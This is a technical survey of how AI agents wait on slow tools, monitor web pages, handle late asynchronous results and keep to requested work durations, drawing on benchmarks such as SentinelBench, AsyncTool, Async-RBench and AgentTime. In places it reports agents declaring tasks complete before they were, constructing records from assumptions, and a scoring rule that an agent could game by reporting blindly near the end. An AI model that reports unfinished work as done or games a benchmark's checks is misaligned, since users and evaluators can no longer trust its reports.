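During some waits, an agent has no output to read and no event to subscribe to. Liu and colleagues give the examples of remote services that answer only at the end and commands that wait for a person. In their three collections of agent runs, between 12 and 18% of tool time went to calls whose progress the researchers couldn't parse. An agent facing such a call needs to estimate when to check again. Claude Code's self-paced loops allow for this. Their tool description, reproduced in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), presents a long delay as a fallback when something else is the main wake signal.

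Evidence on longer waits is mixed. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents through weeks of replayed news, market and social media data on a simulated clock. Some agents chose how long to sleep, some wrote watcher programs, and some managed scheduled jobs. On two tasks that involved operating a website, sleeping could fail badly because agents sometimes skipped entire days without doing meaningful work. On a forecasting task, sleeping did better than scheduled jobs. Agents with scheduled jobs woke more often and kept pushing their forecasts toward certainty. Differences between repeated runs of the same model with the same mechanism were the largest source of variation on every task. Choosing when to look again is a different problem from predicting when a job will end, but these results suggest that a model's choice of delay is unreliable enough to need a backstop.

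Training a model with reinforcement learning to decide when to wait might improve those choices, but She and colleagues left that to future work. *Let it Cook* (2026) does train agents to decide where and how long to wait, though in general decision problems and not with language models running cluster commands. Its objective puts task performance strictly first and rewards waiting only where that doesn't make performance worse. She and colleagues' score, by contrast, lets an agent trade a late result for a saved check.

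For language models, training would also have to account for the time the model takes to answer. She and her colleagues considered subtracting this time from the target wait but found it too variable. Sometimes the model issued the sleep command almost at once, and sometimes it reasoned for so long that the operation finished before it slept at all. When waits are under a minute, a faster server or a shorter chain of reasoning can therefore change the correct sleep time. The experiment doesn't measure how well an agent estimates its own running time, which is a separate skill.

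## SentinelBench: watching a web page until something happens

An agent that starts an operation on a Kubernetes cluster can learn how long such operations typically take. Many other waits have no typical length. A user may want to know when concert tickets go on sale, when a colleague answers an email or when a share reaches a certain price. In monitoring tasks like these, the agent can't make the event happen sooner and often has no basis for guessing when it will happen. It has to keep watching, notice the event soon after it happens, and then report it or act on it.

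*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, reports that agents tend to fail at this in one of two ways. Some reload the page repeatedly, which fills their context and risks a mistake with every extra action. Others give up after a few attempts. The paper attributes both habits to the assumption that the environment changes only when the agent acts. Synchronous training would encourage that assumption, because it is true in a synchronous environment. This explanation is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't test it, because they vary the model and its tools but not its training.

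Real websites make poor tests of monitoring because the event usually happens only once. Microsoft Research's *Tell me when*, published in October 2025, gives the example of waiting for a code repository to reach 10,000 stars. SentinelBench, which Microsoft Research released in June 2026, therefore uses ten imitation web applications, including an email client, a team messenger, a calendar, a stock trading site and a music service.

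### A hundred tasks with a script of events

Each task has a list of events that a server replays over ten minutes, whatever the agent does. Emails arrive, share prices change and new songs appear. The clock starts when the agent opens the first page, so the time spent launching a browser doesn't count. The run ends when the agent opens a contact form to tell the user that the task is complete. Opening the form cancels all remaining events, so an agent can't take back a premature report. A query to the application's database then determines whether the agent succeeded.

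The agent can use any browser software. It has to find changes on the page itself, because it gets no notifications like those that apps send on Gaia2's simulated phone.

| Kind of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, absolute | 18 | Report when a share reaches $520 |
| Passive, relative | 20 | Report when the portfolio is up 5% from its starting value |
| Active, absolute | 23 | Like a new song whose lyrics mention "subway" |
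| Active, relative | 19 | Sell all shares in a company if the price rises 15% |
| No-operation | 20 | Report an email from a person who never writes |

In a passive task, the agent only has to notice the event and report it. In an active task, it also has to act, either to uncover the information (opening each chat to look for an attachment) or to finish the job (placing an order). An agent can judge an absolute condition from a single screenshot. For a relative condition, it has to remember the starting value across checks, and it may lose that value if the harness shortens the history to save space.

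The no-operation tasks penalize agents that report an event without watching for it. A passive task counts as complete if the agent opens the contact form at any time after the event. An agent that had learned that runs last ten minutes could ignore the page, open the form a few seconds before the end, and pass all 38 passive tasks. Without the no-operation tasks, it would score at least 38 of 80, or 48%, which matches the weaker models' real scores. With them, it would fail 20 more tasks, and its 38 passes would amount to 38%. The strategy would also show up in the benchmark's reaction times, since most reports would come minutes after the event.

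Maldaner and colleagues write that an agent can pass a no-operation task only if it is still watching at the end, but the scoring rule requires only that the agent never open the form. Under that rule, an agent that silently stops after one look would apparently also pass, and an agent that never did anything would score 20%.

### `sleep` and `wait_for`

SentinelBench tests a simple browser agent that receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and repeats. The agent is given one of two tools for waiting. One of them, `sleep(time)`, pauses the agent for a set number of seconds, and the agent then has to check the page itself.

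`wait_for(condition, timeout)` takes a condition in ordinary language, such as "a new email to arrive", and a maximum wait. It works as follows:

1. The tool saves the text of the page as a baseline.
2. Once per second, it reads the page again and uses ordinary code to find the passages that differ from the baseline.
3. It discards changes that it has already checked and sends the rest to the language model with the question of whether they satisfy the condition.
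4. If the model answers yes, the tool returns and the agent resumes. Otherwise it keeps watching.
5. At the timeout, it reloads the page and asks about all the changes once more.

`wait_for` uses no tokens while the page is unchanged, and changes that the model rejects don't enter the agent's history. With Claude Code's Monitor tool, the model has to write a script that recognizes the event. `wait_for` uses a model call instead, so it can handle conditions that are hard to express in code.

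The tool also limits how often it asks. After the first rejected change, it waits at least 20 seconds before the next question, then 40, then 60. On a page that changes constantly, it asks about a dozen questions in ten minutes, but it may take up to a minute to ask about the change that matters. The tool also reloads the page after three minutes and again at nine, in case the page doesn't update by itself. If it doesn't, an event in the fourth minute could go unseen for five minutes.

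Dropping changes that the model has already seen could cause errors in counting tasks. If a user wants to be told when three new messages have arrived, and the messages appear in different parts of the page at different times, the model may see them one by one and answer no each time, until the final check considers them together.

### Results over ten minutes

The researchers ran both versions of the agent with three models: GPT-5.4 on its low reasoning setting, the much older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5:9B, a small model they hosted themselves.

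| Model and tool | Tasks completed | Median cost per task | Median tool calls | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, `wait_for` | 75% | $0.23 | 6 | 51.7 s |
| GPT-5.4, `sleep` | 68% | $1.17 | 19.5 | 42.3 s |
| GPT-4o, `wait_for` | 48% | $0.13 | 5 | 22.8 s |
| GPT-4o, `sleep` | 46% | $0.29 | 9.5 | 48.6 s |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, `wait_for` | 48% | $0.01 | 11.5 | 60.1 s |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, `sleep` | 49% | $0.02 | 16 | 123.8 s |

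Reaction time is the time from the event until the agent opens the form, measured only on successful tasks. It depends partly on how fast each model's server responds, so comparing the two tools is more informative than comparing models. With GPT-4o and Qwen, `wait_for` was about twice as fast as `sleep`, but with GPT-5.4, `sleep` was about nine seconds faster. This may be partly because of the limit on questions and because agents with `sleep` checked very often.

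That habit also accounts for most of the cost. When agents chose how long to wait, they slept for five to ten seconds at a time or not at all, and every check was another turn with a longer history. Unlike the agents in She and colleagues' cluster simulation, they were not advised to start with a conservative guess and had no record of earlier waits.

Completion depended much more on the model than on the waiting tool. Going from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 raised the completion rate by 22 to 27 points, while changing the tool moved it by at most seven. The tool had a large effect on cost, which rose fivefold when GPT-5.4 had `sleep` instead of `wait_for`. Maldaner and colleagues conclude that the waiting strategy matters as much as the choice of model, but this is true only of cost.

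Although the totals are similar, `wait_for` did better on passive tasks and `sleep` did better on active ones. Over all three models, agents with `wait_for` completed 78 of 114 attempts at passive tasks, compared with 64 for agents with `sleep`. On active tasks, agents with `sleep` completed 46 of 126 attempts, compared with 36 for agents with `wait_for`, and they were ahead with each model. A likely reason is that `wait_for` reads only the open page. If an agent has the list of chats open and waits for an attachment that is visible only inside a chat, the condition will never be met. An agent that keeps waking up has more chances to open the chats and look.

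Relative conditions had a less consistent effect. Qwen did clearly worse on them with either tool, and GPT-4o did worse only with `wait_for`. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on relative conditions than on absolute ones, which the researchers hadn't expected. The relative group contains fewer active tasks, but that doesn't account for the whole difference.

### Stretching the wait to forty minutes

A setting called the speed factor changes how fast the server replays events. At 0.25, a ten-minute task takes forty minutes. The researchers repeated the GPT-5.4 runs at this speed:

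| | `wait_for` | `sleep` |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 54.8 s | 38.9 s |

With `sleep`, the median cost rose about fourfold, in line with the length of the task, and the most expensive successful run cost $31.15. Some agents quit early, which holds the median down. With `wait_for`, the median cost of the forty-minute runs was about twice that of the ten-minute runs, and one run cost $10.59. Maldaner and colleagues describe the cost of `wait_for` as nearly flat, and within the forty-minute runs a later event did not make a task much more expensive.

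An agent with `sleep` reacted 16 seconds sooner at the median but cost about ten times as much. The speed advantage is uncertain because the reaction times exclude failed tasks and the two versions succeeded on different sets of tasks.

In the longer runs, most failures with `sleep` happened because the agent reported before the event occurred. The same thing had happened in the ten-minute runs, where GPT-5.4 passed 14 of the 20 no-operation tasks with `sleep` and 19 with `wait_for`. In some cases, it filled in the contact form to say it had checked the chats and found no mention of the user. It had read the page correctly but treated the lack of a mention so far as a final answer.

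Each turn gives the model another chance to make that mistake. An agent with a 1% chance of giving up on every turn would still be watching after 30 turns about 74% of the time, but after 120 turns only 30% of the time. The actual decline was milder, from 68% to 56% over all tasks, but for the same reason a harness that calls the model less often can make it appear more patient. With `wait_for`, the typical error was the opposite, and agents sometimes missed the event and were still waiting when the run ended.

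GPT-4o and Qwen rarely reported early on the no-operation tasks and passed 95 to 100% of them with either tool. This may be patience, but an agent that quits silently apparently passes too, so the scores don't show that the models were waiting. In at least one run with `sleep`, GPT-4o made no tool calls.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The comparison covers three models and one browser agent design. If the 100 tasks are treated as independent samples, the seven-point gap in completion between the tools at ten minutes is about one standard error, and the 13-point gap at forty minutes is about two. The evidence that `wait_for` is cheaper is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it raises completion.

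The speed factor doesn't change the 30 seconds that the server gives the agent between the end of the list of events and the close of the run. In a ten-minute run, an event 20 seconds before the end of the list leaves 50 seconds to respond, about the median reaction time of GPT-5.4 with `wait_for`. In a forty-minute run, the same event comes 80 seconds before the end and leaves 110 seconds. Longer runs therefore test patience more severely but leave more time for slow reactions. At ten times normal speed, a task would last one minute plus the 30 seconds, and the score would depend largely on how fast the model responds.

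SentinelBench's designers set the target events at random times and had a language model choose the times of the others. An agent therefore gains nothing from knowing how often real inboxes or share prices change, and the benchmark doesn't test how well an agent can predict waits.

Most of the conditions also stay true once they are met. An email remains in the inbox, for example, so an agent that looks a minute late still succeeds. SentinelBench does not yet include tasks where the condition holds only briefly, such as buying a share during a short dip in its price. In such tasks, 16 seconds could decide the outcome, and the frequent checks that look wasteful on the current tasks could be worthwhile.

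### Other ways to watch a screen

SentinelBench grew out of SentinelStep, a tool Microsoft Research built to make polling more efficient. SentinelStep estimates a polling interval from the task, checking an inbox more often than a company's quarterly results, and adjusts it based on what it observes. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and returns to that state for every later check. This stops the history from growing, and the history can still include the starting value needed to evaluate a relative condition. In the 24-hour simulation by Hunt and colleagues, an agent that polled but saw only the current status used 11,881 tokens, about a thirteenth of what polling with the full history used.

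On an early version of SentinelBench with 28 scenarios, SentinelStep raised success on one-hour tasks from 5.6% to 33.3%, and on two-hour tasks from 5.6% to 38.9%. Most of these long tasks still failed. SentinelStep made little difference on tasks of a minute or less. The percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes out of 18, so the samples were probably small.

More recent work with newer models concerns much shorter waits. After each click, a computer-use agent usually pauses for a fixed time to let the page load. The official scripts for OSWorld, a popular benchmark, set this pause anywhere between zero and ten seconds. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pause with NightWatch, a small model that watches the screen continuously and wakes the agent when the page has settled. It can also interrupt the agent's reasoning if, for example, a dialog box appears.

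With the model MiMo-V2.6-Flash on 100 OSWorld tasks, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the agent's own model calls from 197 to 133 seconds per task, and the success rate was about the same (68.0% against 66.3%). In a separate run, a rule that woke the agent when the pixels stopped changing took 180 seconds against 113 for NightWatch, because a page often pauses while still loading. On 49 web tasks with moving content, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, about as much as the results varied between repeated runs. With the smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate didn't change.

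Su and colleagues did not run NightWatch on SentinelBench, where it would not be enough on its own. It checks general conditions, such as whether the page is still loading, but not the condition the user specified. An inbox with no new mail is settled, so NightWatch would wake the agent at once, and the agent would still need something like `wait_for` to avoid polling.

SentinelBench suggests that developers could also use it to train agents. Training would require many more tasks, produced without the manual checking the current ones needed, and a way to avoid spending ten or forty real minutes on each attempt. Gaia2 saves time by moving its clock forward to the next event whenever the agent sleeps. That is harder with a real browser, which relies on the clock to verify security certificates, run animations and display labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago", so the browser and the server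 would have to share one simulated clock.

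## AsyncTool and Async-RBench: tool results that arrive late or out of order

When an agent has other work to do, asynchronous tool calls let it do that work while it waits for a result. The model immediately gets a handle, which identifies the pending call, and receives the result some turns later, perhaps after the results of calls it made afterwards. Background shell commands work this way, and database queries, bookings and questions to people can too.

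### Two tasks and three open calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheaper of two flights to Oslo and to email the March sales total to the finance team. The two price lookups and the sales query are slow, while the booking and the email finish immediately.

| Turn | New result | What the model does | Calls still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Looks up the price at airline 1 | Price 1 |
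| 2 | None | Looks up the price at airline 2 | Price 1, price 2 |
| 3 | None | Starts the sales query | Price 1, price 2, sales |
| 4 | Price 2: $310 | Waits | Price 1, sales |
| 5 | Sales: $48,200 | Sends the email | Price 1 |
| 6 | Price 1: $280 | Books with airline 1 | None |

The model has to keep track of which calls are still pending, which task each one belongs to and which steps depend on its result. Waiting at turn 4 is correct because the booking needs both prices and the email needs the sales figure. A model that fails to do this might book with airline 2, look up the first price again, or make up a sales total and send it. At turn 5, it might report that it has finished without having booked the flight.

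Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrency without Model Changes*, give an upper limit on how much faster an agent can be if it works this way:

$$R = \frac{T_{\rm LLM} + T_{\rm tool}}{\max(T_{\rm LLM}, T_{\rm cp})}$$

Here $T_{\rm LLM}$ is the time the model spends generating text, $T_{\rm tool}$ is the total time of all tool calls, and $T_{\rm cp}$ is the tool time along the longest chain of calls that must run in sequence. If the price lookups take 90 and 40 seconds, the sales query takes 60 and the model writes for 30, the limit is 220/90, or about 2.4. The agent can't quite reach it, because it can't write the booking until the last price has arrived.

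Real tasks often have longer chains of dependent steps, since an agent usually has to read a file before editing it. Feng and colleagues' system was 1.4 times as fast as ordinary tool calls on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, and 1.26 times as fast on web search tasks.

### How the result gets back to the model

In the usual format for tool use, a result must come directly after its call in the model's history, which leaves no place for one that arrives three turns later. OpenAI changed the format in *Async tool calling*, where a developer marks a tool with `async: true` and the model continues without waiting for the result. The developer's application runs the tool and later sends the result with the ID of the original call, so the model can match the two.

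When the model runs out of independent work, it can call an ordinary blocking tool to wait for particular results. The application should send the results before the status of the wait, so that the model has them when it resumes. Questions to the user can work the same way. For example, the model can ask who a report is for, gather facts in the meantime, and wait only when its next step depends on the answer.

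Feng and colleagues keep the usual format and change the harness, which answers every call immediately with a placeholder and inserts the real results between turns. The model can pass a placeholder to a later call as though it were the real value. The harness also enforces the dependencies between calls. By default it runs tools in the order the model called them, and it runs them in parallel only if the developer has declared what each tool reads and writes and the calls don't conflict. If a call fails, the harness cancels the calls that depend on it. The harness therefore does much of the tracking, but it can't choose a flight before both prices are in.

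Existing models could use the placeholders without further training or loss of accuracy. But OpenAI supports its own format only on GPT-6 Astra and later models. This suggests that OpenAI trained those models to use the format, though its documentation doesn't say so.

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) had models write their own control programs in a new programming language that no model had trained on. When the task required delegating subtasks asynchronously to other runs of the model, GPT-5.4 did so validly in 9 of 24 trials and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. It is unclear from these trials which part of OpenAI's training made the difference.

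### Tasks in the Model Context Protocol

Many harnesses connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The Agentic AI Foundation dates the current Tasks extension to the protocol's July 2026 version. As Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes it, the extension is for work such as CI runs, batch jobs and human approvals, and a slow call proceeds as follows:

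1. The harness states in its request that it can handle tasks.
2. The server decides whether to return the result directly or to create a task. For a task, it returns an ID, a status, a lifetime and a suggested polling interval.
3. The harness polls until the task has completed, failed or been cancelled. If the server supports notifications, the harness can subscribe to those instead.
4. A completed task contains what the original call would have returned.

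The harness does the polling, so the requests don't enter the model's history or use tokens. At the five-second interval in the specification's example, a 25-minute CI run takes 300 requests. The harness can also store the ID and resume polling after a crash.

The harness also controls what the model sees in the meantime. If it shows the model nothing until the task ends, the model is blocked, just as with an ordinary call. In an experimental version, Model Context Protocol (2025) let the server supply a message for the model as an immediate result, so the model could do other work, but described this as provisional.

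The full specification, also titled *Tasks*, contains two rules that could mislead an agent. The status `completed` includes tool calls that returned an error, so a harness that passes on only the status would report some failed jobs as done. Hunt and colleagues' board showed three failed delegated jobs as done in the same way. Cancellation is only a request. The server must acknowledge it but may still finish the work, and the harness may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request. A flight booking could therefore go through after the agent tried to cancel it, and the agent might never find out.

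### Voice agents that keep talking

In a spoken conversation, a blocking call means silence. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* gives the example of a user who asks a voice agent to book a flight and then asks for the time in New York while the booking runs. Function calls in this interface don't block by default. The application that returns the booking result can choose what the model does with it:

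- With `INTERRUPT`, the model announces the booking at once and, in the example, never answers the question about the time.
- With `WHEN_IDLE`, it answers the question first and then announces the booking.
- With `SILENT`, it adds the result to its context and mentions it only if the user asks.

Google Cloud warns that, even with these settings, the model may talk about a silent result and sometimes calls the booking function again while the first call is pending. Google Cloud suggests that the application ignore the duplicate call, which prevents a double booking even if the model keeps making it. It also suggests having the model say that the booking is under way, because users who hear nothing tend to ask "are you there?", which can trigger a duplicate call.

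In OpenAI's GPT-Live, one model handles the conversation and passes other work to a separate backend. OpenAI trained the voice model to paraphrase results that the application wants it to speak. The application has to keep the work consistent. For example, if the user changes an appointment from Friday to Thursday, the application has to discard the Friday result when it arrives. Interrupting the voice model doesn't stop the backend. Before retrying a failed call, the application should check whether the first attempt went through.

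Support for asynchronous tool calls differs between models. According to OpenAI's developer notes, copied on the site Glama, the older beta voice model doesn't support them and may handle pending calls badly. At Google, the older Gemini 2.5 Live continues during a call while the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash Live preview waits, according to an answer in the forum thread *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*. Some developers want the model to wait. In *Disabling asynchronous tool calling with gpt-realtime*, tmtcam-042 wanted OpenAI's model to ignore all input until a call returned, and another forum user suggested muting the microphone.

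### AsyncTool: switching tasks at the right time

*AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 19 models use the waiting time on one task to work on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote 358 tasks from two existing tool-use benchmarks so that later calls depend on earlier ones, and human annotators corrected the results. The tasks were then combined into 712 sets of two or three. In one set, the agent has to compare two files and rename one, turn a list of numbers into text, and comment on a social media post about ethics. It needs the post's ID from an earlier call before it can write the comment.

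The model makes one call per turn, and the environment returns a message that the result isn't ready yet. Shi and colleagues score the model at three levels. The step level measures whether the model chose the right tools and arguments. The sub-task level counts a single task as correct if the required calls and the final state of the environment both match the reference. The task level requires this for every task in the set.

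GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 96 out of 100 for choosing tools and completing 67% of single tasks and 38% of full sets. The figure for full sets is lower mostly because a set requires completing two or three tasks. A model with an independent 67% chance of completing each task would complete about 45% of the pairs and 30% of the triples, or 35% of this mix.

The effect of the delay is clearer from models that Shi and colleagues also ran with immediate results. Weighting their results by the number of sets of each size gives these completion rates:

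| Model | Immediate results | Delayed results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 16% | 7% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 13% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40% | 31% |

Three of the four models lost more than half of their successes. Many failures resemble the mistakes that could happen at turn 4 of the flight example. Weaker models went on to the next step of the same task, sometimes with made-up arguments. They also forgot tasks, or called a flight-booking tool when they should have continued processing data. The researchers suspect that the forgetting comes from too little training on handling several tasks at once. Showing the models a successful example in the prompt helped somewhat, raising Qwen2.5-72B from 31% to 35%.

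With a delay of two turns, GPT-4.1 fell from 38% to 26%, although Qwen-Max rose from 26% to 31%. The test itself may cause part of the difficulty, because the published prompt tells the model to make one call per turn until everything is complete and gives it no way to wait. When every task has a call pending, any call the model makes is premature or redundant.

To measure efficiency, Shi and colleagues use the same-task streak, the longest run of consecutive turns that a model spends on one task. GPT-4.1 combined a short streak with the highest score. Some small models switched just as often but failed most sets, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did well with longer streaks. They conclude that the best models switch at the right moments and keep track of each task, and that frequent switching alone doesn't help. The measure is rough because every turn lengthens the streak once only one task remains.

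In successful runs, GPT-4.1 needed 6.7 turns for two tasks and 10.6 for three. Qwen3-8B needed slightly fewer (6.6 and 9.2) but completed only 11% of the sets, which were probably the easier ones.

Shi and colleagues note that the source benchmarks limit the range of tasks and tools, and that relying on Gemini 2.5 Pro made the dataset expensive and introduced errors that people had to correct. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so their completion rates are weak evidence of how current models perform.

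### Async-RBench: deciding what a late result changes

In AsyncTool, the agent requests and needs every result. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents with results that may be outdated, incomplete or redundant. A main agent delegates parts of a task to subagents and keeps working while they run. *Async-RBench* adapts 200 tasks from five existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench and Gaia2, and assigns 25 to each of eight situations. For each situation, the table gives an example and the average response score (out of 100) of nine agents.

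| Situation | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late authoritative result | An invoice's details arrive after the agent has checked its summary table | 29.1 |
| Outdated result | An old offer arrives after the agent has saved a newer agreement | 40.2 |
| Conflicting results | New evidence arrives after the agent has ranked the causes of a slow database | 31.2 |
| Duplicate report | A message that work is complete arrives a second time | 8.6 |
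| Partial result | Some columns arrive before the complete merge of two spreadsheets | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | A subagent declines its part of a set of deliveries | 12.2 |
| Wider scope | An audio file arrives after the agent has planned to add it to a single slide | 57.5 |
| Slow subagent | A key diagnosis is late while fewer subagents can run at once | 60.7 |

Subagents finish at unpredictable times, which would make runs hard to compare. The benchmark's software therefore holds each result until the main agent reaches a suitable point, such as having received an earlier report. It adds at most one new result to each call of the main agent and releases any held result after a maximum delay.

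For each task, the researchers wrote a contract that the agents never see. It lists what the agent must change in response to the key result, what it must keep, what it must not do and what it must check, as well as the required outcome. The response score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{P + Q}{2},$$

where $P$ is the average over those four process requirements, leaving out any that don't apply, and $Q$ is the score for the outcome. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. The contract prohibited nothing, so $P$ was 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so $Q$ was 1 and the score was 83.3.

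Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score, 45.1, and Gemini 3 Flash High had the lowest, 19.2. A program written with knowledge of each contract scored 96 to 99, so agents can satisfy the contracts. When the researchers replayed what three of the agents would have done without seeing the key result, the scores were between 4 and 16. So the agents respond to late results, but often badly.

The two lowest scores need more caution because an agent that ends its run before the key result arrives scores zero, which Zeng and colleagues acknowledge mixes early endings with bad responses. For a duplicate report, the correct response is mostly to leave finished work alone, so an agent that had completed everything and stopped before the duplicate arrived would also score zero. This may partly explain the low average of 8.6. A harness could also drop an exact repeat of a message before the model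 sees it, but it couldn't as easily recognize an outdated offer.

Zeng and colleagues also compared asynchronous delivery with batched delivery, in which the main agent gets all the results once every subagent has finished. All nine agents completed fewer tasks with asynchronous delivery. The average fell from 29.7% to 26.0%, and the drops for individual agents ranged from 1.0 to 6.0 points. With 600 runs per agent in each mode, many of the individual drops could be chance, but it is unlikely that all nine are. Eight of the nine agents also used more tokens. For a task without a deadline, this favors a harness that waits for all the subagents, though waiting gives up the usual reason for working asynchronously, which is to finish sooner.

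In some cases, the main agent ended the run too early. Qwen3.5 27B gave its final answer on a scheduling task before a subagent had returned the second set of plans, and the shutdown cancelled that subagent. A harness could prevent this by not letting a run end while required calls are open. In a database recovery task, two agents acted before any report had arrived and constructed records from assumptions instead of decoding the log. Both had succeeded with batched delivery, but Zeng and colleagues don't claim that asynchronous delivery caused the failures.

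The paper lists further limits. Each task has only one key result, so the benchmark doesn't test overlapping key results. The controlled timing may not match when results arrive in real use, and the main agent and its subagents always use the same model. The subagents ran separately for each delivery mode, so differences in their work add noise to the comparison. The contracts may also leave out some valid responses.

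As a remedy, Zeng and colleagues instructed agents to rebuild the whole remaining plan after every result. This raised the response scores of three agents by 2.6 to 3.5 points and increased model calls by 7.5% to 10.2%. The researchers did not report whether the agents followed the instruction, so the gain could be small because the agents often ignored it or because they made the same mistakes in the new plans.

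## AgentTime: working for a requested length of time

An agent's own work takes time, on top of the time it spends waiting for tools, web pages and subagents. A user about to go into a meeting might ask an agent to keep improving a program for an hour. The agent has to know when the hour is up and find useful work to do until then.

### How a model can tell the time

A language model generates text one token at a time, with no internal clock to record how long each token takes. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example that the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-center chip, 8 through an online service and 20 on a consumer graphics card. Models are trained on text about how long such work takes people, but they have no access to their own speed.

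They can still infer time from their context. A test runner may print "Finished in 2.34s", a directory listing shows when files last changed, and an agent with a shell can run `date`. Harnesses can also supply the time. *Time-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a Codex option, added in June 2026, that inserts the current time into the history before the model's requests and gives the model a clock tool. Either way, the model gets a reading only between stretches of generated text, so if it reasons for ten minutes without calling a tool, it gets no reading during that time.

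*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models also use the length of the text as a stand-in for elapsed time. If each token takes $v$ seconds, $n$ tokens take $nv$ seconds. This works for a model's own output when the server's speed is steady, but not for a user's messages, since a user can spend minutes typing one sentence or paste a thousand words at once.

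Wang and colleagues showed six open models pairs of chatbot answers and asked which had taken longer to generate. The models were right 67 to 92% of the time without hints, and 93 to 100% of the time with token counts in the prompt. When the prompt also contained timestamps that contradicted the lengths, the two reasoning models followed the timestamps and were right at least 94% of the time, while the other four fell below 50%. So the models can use length to judge which answer took longer, and some rely on timestamps when the two conflict, but neither requires a sense of how many seconds have passed.

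### The tasks and the timer

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests whether agents can work for a requested length of time, forecast how long a task will take them, and estimate afterwards how long it took. It uses 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding a program from its compiled version. It removes the benchmarks' time limits, so the agents decide when to stop.

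AgentTime tests whether agents work for the requested length of time by running each task three times, in fresh sessions, with a different requested duration each time. Each duration is usually four times as long as the one before, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. Across the benchmark, the requests range from about a minute to 60 hours. The prompt tells the agent to work "for a full" 20 minutes, for example, and to complete the task as well as it can in that time.

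A timer outside the sandbox measures each run, and the agent can't see or change it. Agents can check the time with their ordinary tools, and the researchers added a clock for the question tasks, which have no other tools. The benchmark therefore tests how well agents manage their time with access to a clock. Nothing stops an agent at the requested time or sends it back to work if it finishes early. The only time limit is a hidden cutoff at twice the task's longest requested time, which 41 runs reached.

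### Keeping to the requested time

The main experiment compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, both in Codex, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. A run is on time if its length is within 5% of the requested time.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation | Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
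| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

The typical deviation is a geometric mean. For $n$ runs with actual runtimes $T_i$ and requested runtimes $R_i$, it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\ln\frac{T_i}{R_i}\right|\right),$$

so a run that takes half the requested time and a run that takes double both count as a factor of 2.

This measure is more informative than the share of runs on time, because the 5% band is narrow for short requests. An agent asked to work for 75 seconds has to finish within four seconds of that, and a single model call may take longer than four seconds. Astra ran late 226 times, 167 of them on a task's shortest request, and the median overrun was about 15%.

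Fable's misses are larger and go in both directions. On the shortest requests, 79% of its runs went over, and the median runtime was 1.8 times the requested time. On the longest, 89% ended early, and the median runtime was about 30% of the requested time.

The last column of the table comes from fitting a line to the logarithms of the runtimes. For runs of the same task,

$$\ln T = a_{\rm task} + b \ln R,$$

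where $a_{\rm task}$ allows each task its own natural length. If $b = 1$, the runtime grows in proportion to the request, and if $b = 0$, the request makes no difference. The fitted slopes are 0.90 for Astra, 0.58 for Sol and 0.24 for Fable. Asking for 16 times longer multiplies the runtime by $16^b$, which gives the table's 12.1, 5.0 and 1.9. Comparing runs within a task matters because the researchers gave longer requests to harder tasks, which take longer anyway. Pooling all the tasks raises Fable's slope to 0.59 and makes it look far more responsive than it is.

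Fable mostly works for as long as the task seems to need. On one exam question, it took 2.3, 2.8 and 2.4 minutes when asked to work for 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. On a longer terminal task, it took 21.5, 21.0 and 22.2 minutes for the same three requests. Its slope is higher, at 0.77, on five benchmarks of open-ended work, where an agent can always improve the result further. On one optimization problem, it worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked for 10, 40 and 150. Its working time rose almost in proportion to the request but was only about a third as long.

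### Swapping the harnesses

Since Fable ran in Claude Code and the other two models in Codex, the harness could explain part of the gap. To check, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code on 34 of the tasks, with requests of up to 80 minutes. These are the within-task slopes:

| | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

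Changing the model moves the slope by about 0.7, and changing the harness moves it by about 0.15. Sol and Astra also differ a lot in the same harness, so there is good evidence that most of the gap comes from the model. The swapped runs went through a different provider, but repeating some of Fable's original runs through that provider moved the slope by only 0.06.

The harness did affect how often Astra was on time, which fell from 61% in Codex to 27% in Claude Code. Astra's steps took a median of 25 seconds in Claude Code, so a 75-second request allows only about three steps. The change of provider may also explain part of the drop.

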